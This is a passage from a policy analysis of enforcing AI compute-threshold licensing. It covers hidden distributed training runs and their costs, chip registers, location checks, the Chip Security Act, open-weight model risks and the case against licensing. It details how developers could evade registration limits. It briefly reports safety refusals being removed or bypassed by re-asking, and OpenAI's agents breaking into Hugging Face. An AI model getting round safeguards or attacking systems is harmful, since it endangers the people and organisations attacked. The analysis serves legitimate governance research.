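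Most distributed training is not an attempt to evade the law. Few places can supply enough electricity for a whole frontier run, so developers have good reason to split it across sites. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Inspectors could find each of these large sites, but a licensing law would still have to count the compute used in the whole run. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold at every site.

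Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" only for training that one organisation coordinates, and "decentralised" for training in which volunteers contribute the chips and nobody is in charge. A decentralised project would be hard to license because there might be no company to apply for the licence and no operator for officials to order to stop. If one participant left, the others could continue. No project had become fully decentralised by 2025, although some developers were aiming for that.

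### The largest public runs

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on different continents that synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The training data had about a trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

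Covenant-72B was the largest published run that used a version of DiLoCo, according to Rahman's May 2026 analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The table compares both runs with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model | Training compute | Share of GPT-5's compute | Share of a 10^26 FLOP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.09% | 0.06% |
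| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 100% | 66% |

The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more compute than GPT-5, so the gap is likely wider than the table shows. Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

However, the training compute used in public runs rose eightfold in about 16 months. At that pace, a public run would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly three and a half years, though two runs are weak evidence for a trend. These projects also had small budgets, so they do not show what a rich company or a government could do.

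### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated what it would take to train a large model in secret. Rahman assumed the law requires registration of any site with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the strictest limit anyone has proposed. A developer therefore uses only smaller sites, connects them at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years.

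Rahman first works out how much of the chips' effort would be wasted:

useful compute = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The first, η_H, covers the loss from synchronising rarely, usually 2% to 10%. The second, η_comp, covers the loss from compressing the messages, only about 1%. The third, η_rep, covers the loss from averaging many copies that have learned different things. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually causes the largest loss. The last, η_act, applies only if the model is too big for one site and must be split across several.

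Rahman applies a further penalty, χ, because small sites can hold only small models. Training a small model with a lot of compute gives a worse result than training a larger one with the same compute.

For example, the cheapest way Rahman found to reach 10^25 FLOP uses 34 sites, each with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Together the sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at a single site when η is 0.37. Because χ is about 0.63, the finished model is only as good as one trained efficiently with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

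| Useful compute | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

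Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold in this way. These figures support that conclusion, but the method is expensive. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training at one site, though many companies could afford $31 million. At 10^26 FLOP, the plan looks absurd for a business. A single site could do the same work in two years with about 3,900 H100s, if each performed 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, whereas the hidden network needs 19 times as many. The network would also produce a model no better than one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute.

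Training spread across many sites does not require unusual hardware. Rahman's cheapest network at the scale of Llama 3.1 uses the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, and the analysis also covers chips from Google and Huawei. Memory matters as well as speed, because it limits the size of the model a site can hold. A register that left out older chips would therefore miss a lot of useful hardware.

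The two-year limit is generous to the developer. It comes from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance, software efficiency and spending. A run that lasts longer than T would lose to one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At recent growth rates T is about four and a half months. It reaches two years only if an international agreement slows progress sharply. Rahman says that the conclusion would survive a limit of six months, but the 34-site network would do only a quarter of its work in that time. The developer would need more than four times as many chips, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

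However, the 16-chip limit makes hiding look more expensive than it is today, because the EU's AI Act and the three American state laws regulate developers and do not require anyone to register small data centres. A developer that only had to avoid detection by satellite could use fewer, larger sites, which Rahman finds much more efficient at the upper end of the range.

The estimates for the largest networks are also uncertain. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, then extended them to thousands of sites. The analysis also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good training data. But some of its original assumptions were too pessimistic. It first assumed that messages could be compressed 16-fold, while Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with almost no loss of quality.

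Kryś and colleagues agree with Rahman that regulators can no longer assume a large training run needs a large site. They also expect the later stages of training, such as tuning a model to reason better, to be easier to distribute than the first stage. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how a developer can use its chips, but not how many it needs. Rahman estimates that a hidden run needs more chips, which gives governments their best chance of noticing it.

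### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rated six countermeasures. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, since nobody has tried these measures against a hidden training run.

| Measure | Effect on companies and private groups | Effect on governments that cheat | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
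| Registering sites by chip memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The studies differ a little on how likely internet traffic is to reveal a divided training run. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might detect one if they shared information about which machines communicate and how much, although a developer could probably disguise the pattern. Rahman is more pessimistic because the messages are encrypted and small enough for an ordinary household connection. Sharing information seems worth trying for rented chips, but it would not help with chips that a developer owns.

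Existing proposals define a reportable site by its processing speed alone. Counting memory as well is an easy improvement. Rahman would also register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would add about 50% to the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run, and the developer would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model.

Officials would have to inspect several suspected sites at once, because a network can keep training after losing one site and the operator could clear the rest before inspectors arrived. A nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provides a precedent for short-notice inspections, allowing 18 a year.

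### What smuggling shows about tracking today

Any register would have to work much better than today's export controls, which rely heavily on sellers checking their buyers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that they included a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. In an earlier case, the alleged route ran through Thailand and Malaysia.

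Reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to a US senator's office quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $25,000 a chip, the price Rahman uses for an H100, the combined minimum of $800 million would buy 32,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. The number would be nearer 20,000 if the price included servers, and lower still if smugglers charge more than the normal price, as they probably do. These networks still appear to have moved chips on the scale of a frontier data centre.

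Manufacturers can also be wrong about who their first customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Many of these cases remain allegations, and nobody can count the shipments that went unnoticed. But if the allegations are even partly true, a developer with money and a few front companies could gather enough chips for the smaller networks in Rahman's table.

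### Chip registers and resale reports

Under a chip register, manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and tell the government who bought it. Each owner would have to report when it sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Officials would keep the records, compare them with customs data and inspect a sample of sites to see whether the chips were there.

Starting a register of chips would be fairly easy because, as Ansari notes, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Resale is harder to track, since the manufacturer no longer controls the chip and smugglers won't report sales honestly. Governments could hold the last registered owner responsible for any missing chip, which would give owners a reason to check their buyers. If the fine were charged per chip, the total would grow with the number diverted.

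A register should be particularly useful against distributed training. If one company, or several companies with the same owner, placed 16 chips in each of 34 buildings, officials would see the pattern and could ask why. However, the register would have to include chips sold before it began. Rahman warns that a developer could exceed a threshold without officials knowing by mixing tracked chips with older, unregistered ones. The government would have to require existing owners to declare their chips, and some would not.

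### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Officials could check whether each chip is where the register says it is by timing its replies to trusted servers. Light travels about 186 miles in a millisecond, so if a server's message and the chip's reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip cannot be more than about 186 miles away. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the idea, estimates that comparing replies to several servers would locate a chip with a typical error of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates an error of about 20 miles at best.

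Either figure is good enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But an error of 20 miles could hide a move from a registered data centre to a secret one in the same city, and no location check can show who is using a chip over the internet. Location checks are therefore more useful for export control than for licensing. As Rahman argues, they may help most against a hidden network by drawing attention to chips that stop replying.

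Manufacturers would do most of the technical work. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* thinks that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips. The article adds that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that owners could deceive some location checks, and that nobody has tested them at scale.

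In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, which is a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since partly demonstrated this. On 30 November it announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

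Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also reports that the software's signed identity checks work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A well-equipped owner might still fake a chip's location.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but both houses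 still have to vote.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods the Commerce Department could choose from, including audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and timed signals like those described above. A certificate would be the weakest of these, because the company would be vouching for itself. According to the Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, an earlier text said that it did not require kill switches. Officials might therefore learn that a chip had moved without being able to turn it off.

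*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the slow timetable in the committee's version. Commerce would have a year to require basic tracking and another year to finish studying stronger methods. It could then take two more years to require them. If the president signed the bill this month, Commerce might not require the stronger methods until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that audits need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect inspectors.

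The Act has a more basic limitation as a way to enforce licences, because it covers only chips that leave the United States. An American developer could place chips in 34 buildings across Texas without triggering any of its checks. The committee's version would allow but not require Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip. Detecting undeclared training at home would require Congress to make that record compulsory and extend it to chips inside the country.

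### Rewards for insiders

Employees can reveal what satellites and registers miss. They also become harder to control as a network grows, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 20 people and 87% with 100. A developer could hide what the chips were doing from most of its technicians, but some would still become suspicious of a company that kept 16 expensive chips in each of dozens of anonymous rooms.

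Governments would have to reward informants, protect them and investigate their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026 and sent to the House, would set up such a scheme for illegal chip exports. Informants would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for reporting a violation. Manufacturers could help by telling their distributors and repair staff how to use the scheme.

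An engineer who exposed an undeclared training run would get nothing under this bill unless somebody had also broken export law. Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training, but it would need much larger fines than the American state laws allow. Those laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. An informant who received 10 to 30 percent of that would get $100,000 to $300,000, which may not tempt a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The same share of a $100 million fine would be at least $10 million.

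## Small actors who run AI models on their own hardware

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer needs no staff or cloud provider, so there is nobody to notice or report it, whereas a network of secret sites needs technicians, any of whom might report it. A licensing law could try to cover people who, on their own hardware, train a model from scratch, train a downloaded model further, or only run one (inference).

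### What one graphics card can do

Suppose a gaming graphics card performs 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a quarter of a realistic rate for an H100. It would perform about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP a year and need roughly 32,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Hobbyists can pool their cards, but public projects that do this remain far below the thresholds.

The other two activities need very little computation. Further training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of new data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token. The table uses a model with 32 billion parameters, about the largest that fits on one gaming graphics card.

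| Activity | Computation | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch to California's threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 years |
| Training from scratch to the EU's threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 years |
| Further training on 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 5 hours |
| Writing a million tokens | 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP | At least 11 minutes |

Small actors can do only two things with a model, train it further or run it (inference), and a compute threshold leaves them free to do both. Further training can weaken safety by removing the refusals that a developer trained into the weights. At inference, users can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a result that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 when it makes repeated attempts. None of the thresholds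 Ansari reviewed, including the one in the EU's AI Act, imposes duties on inference.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from six to 12 months earlier. The lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

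Larger open-weight models come closer to the frontier, but they need servers. Between January and May 2026, the best of them trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, so the longer estimate is probably a better guide to how open models perform on unfamiliar work.

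Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models, which matters more for licensing. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

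CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, reached similar results. It rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, but significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its own result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

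Even a model some months behind the most advanced ones can do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

### What falling costs do to a fixed threshold

The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Open models lower the price further. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, on hacking tasks that both always solved.

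Training has become more efficient too, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Model | Weights | Training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute would cover GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and none of these figures include the compute used for any stronger model whose answers a developer may have trained on. Still, a fixed threshold can evidently miss both small actors and the developers who supply their models.

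Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. To keep up, lawmakers would have to cut the compute threshold tenfold roughly every two years.

### Five places to apply a rule

If a government can't identify the risky cases by compute, it has to choose someone or something else to regulate. The party counts in this table are rough.

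| Point of control | Parties regulated | Chance of detecting a breach | Intrusion on privacy | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Millions | High on hosted services, close to zero at home | High | Hosting companies check licences, government audits them |
| Seller of hardware | A few chip makers and thousands of shops | Good for new cards, poor for second-hand ones | Moderate | Makers and shops, supervised by government |
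| Developer who releases weights | Dozens | Very high, because publication is public | Low | Licensing authority |
| Site that hosts models | Hundreds | High on large sites, low for private copying | Low for removing files, high for reading requests | Hosting companies, under government orders |
| Harmful act | Only offenders | Uneven, and often low for hackers abroad | Low for everyone else | Police and courts |

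#### Users

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes that anyone who uses an advanced AI system should first pass an online course and exam, which would take 5 to 12 hours in total. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Companies that offer advanced systems would have to check that each customer has a licence. Governments would audit both the issuers and the companies, and penalise those that broke the rules.

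If ten million people took the course, they would spend 50 to 120 million hours on it, or at least 25,000 years of full-time work. The course might prevent careless mistakes, but criminals could pass the exam too. The proposal compares its licence with firearms licences but leaves out background checks, the part that deals with dangerous people, because they would cost too much and slow the scheme down. The proposal also predicts that the cheapest and most convenient issuers will win the most customers, which would tempt issuers to make the exam easy.

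The proposal would cover systems in the EU AI Act's high-risk category. That category depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, such as recruitment or medical care, so it does not reliably identify general-purpose models that could help with an attack. Above all, the licence depends on a company checking it, and nobody does this when a person runs a downloaded model at home.

Ansari's review of 20 ways to govern inference shows how much enforcement depends on the provider. Commercial products already exist for 15 of them. Providers identify account holders, count tokens, limit how fast customers can send requests, filter answers and suspend offenders. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only six against a moderately capable one and three against the most capable. None was adequate against a government running its own servers. These are mostly one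 researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. A model on a private machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring, so Ansari relies instead on controls over hardware.

#### Sellers of hardware

Controls on hardware suit data-centre chips much better than gaming cards. Shops sell gaming cards to huge numbers of people who want to play games, and a sales record would not show how a buyer used the card. Its power use would not show this either, because running a model at home looks much like playing a demanding game. Owners can also resell their cards privately.

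A rule for bulk purchases would be more reasonable. Rahman's proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory at one site equals the memory of 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. It would cover someone building a small cluster but not ordinary buyers, so it would not stop anyone from running a capable model on a single card.

#### Developers who release weights

Few organisations can train a strong open-weight model, and those that publish one announce it. An authority could require them to test the model before release, without monitoring what people run on their own hardware. It would have to act before release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

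The tests would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's researchers usually got past the refusal by asking again. A developer can't monitor or ban users of a downloaded model, so an authority should judge what the model can do with its refusals removed.

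The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as other developers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly publish capable models that have passed an independent risk evaluation. This might produce more evaluations than a voluntary scheme, but laboratories would again have a reason to prefer lenient evaluators.

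The greater difficulty is that the leading open models come from China, and an American authority cannot refuse Z.ai permission to publish in Beijing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points. Just Security objects that American controls on open models would force developers to identify everyone who downloads them, which would defeat the purpose of open release and do little about domestic misuse. Only an agreement among the main countries that produce models would fully close this gap.

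#### Hosting sites

Many people who use large open models rent access from companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, because the models don't fit on a home computer. These hosts can reach users whom the original developer cannot. A host can run a filter as a program separate from the model, so the filter still works if a customer has retrained the model to stop refusing requests.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise favors focusing on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools, and thinks that policymakers overrate controls on chips. Both positions are convincing for rented models, but customers lose some privacy because a host that looks for abuse must examine what they write. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its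 abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90. Hosts can also remove dangerous weights from public download pages, but people who already have copies can pass them on.

#### The harmful act

A government can also leave the tools unregulated and punish fraud, hacking or attempts to make weapons. This option intrudes least on everyone else and doesn't require defining a frontier model. It deters people who expect to be caught, but it works badly against an anonymous hacker in another country. Punishing someone who caused an epidemic also would not undo the harm.

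### The case against wide licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting access to AI is impractical. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and as training becomes cheaper, officials would have to watch more computers and use harsher methods to keep the same control. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the rate Ansari gives, then in about nine and a half years one gaming card running for a year could produce a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Nobody can forecast algorithmic progress that far ahead, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on the exact date.

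Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power. A licence that only rich companies can obtain leaves fewer developers, and products that depend on the same model share its weaknesses. They compare this with the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Requiring a licence only for a few very capable models would reduce these risks but not remove them, since those models matter most for competition.

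Commercial interests complicate the argument on both sides. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both open-weight and closed models, organised an industry letter defending open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter late and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and sells access to closed ones.

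Guha and colleagues' warning about the volume of applications is a decisive objection to licensing small actors. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them modified versions of others. Reviewing each one for an hour would take one official about 1,000 working years.

#### Speech and privacy

American courts may treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to share ideas, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another article in Lawfare instead regards language models as pure speech, which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test to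 restrict them.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but recommends building its protections into any licence. The Supreme Court has set a useful precedent with film censors, who must decide quickly and allow prompt court review of any refusal. A similar rule would have given Anthropic a faster route of appeal in June 2026.

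Privacy is a stronger objection to licensing the use of models on personal hardware than to licensing their release. People run models at home partly to keep medical records, legal papers or private thoughts off company servers. To enforce a ban on unlicensed use, officials would have to search personal computers or require them to run software that reports on their owners.

#### The encryption controls of the 1990s

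The United States has tried to control software before. In the early 1990s, the law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed matter. Volunteers overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

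This history is a strong argument against tracking down copies of published weights, but a weaker one against licensing their release. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a description of the mathematics, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model without thousands of chips. And encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

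### Are some capabilities too dangerous to publish?

The usual reply to critics is that a few capabilities could cause so much harm that even one malicious user in a million would be too many. Developers can't fix a weak safeguard in an open model after release, as they can with a closed one, so if they misjudge an open model's risks, they can't undo the mistake.

Defenders of openness point out that the same models can help people under attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated and says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

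Both views are partly right, because the balance of benefit and harm differs between dangers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, so open tools that find software flaws may do more good than harm once companies are ready to use them. Nobody can fix human immune systems that way, so the case for refusing a release is much stronger for a model that gives real help with biological weapons than for one that is good at hacking, provided the authority can test for the difference.

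### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whatever tools the attackers have. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders without knowing which chatbot the customer consulted. These defences also work against attacks that use foreign or stolen models, which domestic licences can't control.

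AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. Truth on the Market advocates a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose combining such preparation with technical safeguards and new standards for open models.

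Resilience is also hard to enforce, because it needs action from thousands of hospitals, water companies and small businesses, whereas a licence applies to a few developers. Many of these organisations have old equipment and no security staff, and much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. Governments would have to set minimum standards for essential services and pay for some of the work. The Firefox case had a narrower remedy, since the browser's developers could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

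The two approaches can support each other. If an authority delayed an open release by three months when open models were four months behind, defenders would have seven months to prepare. To use that time well, they would need to know what to repair, so the authority could require the developer to give them early access to the model and tell them about the flaws it had found.
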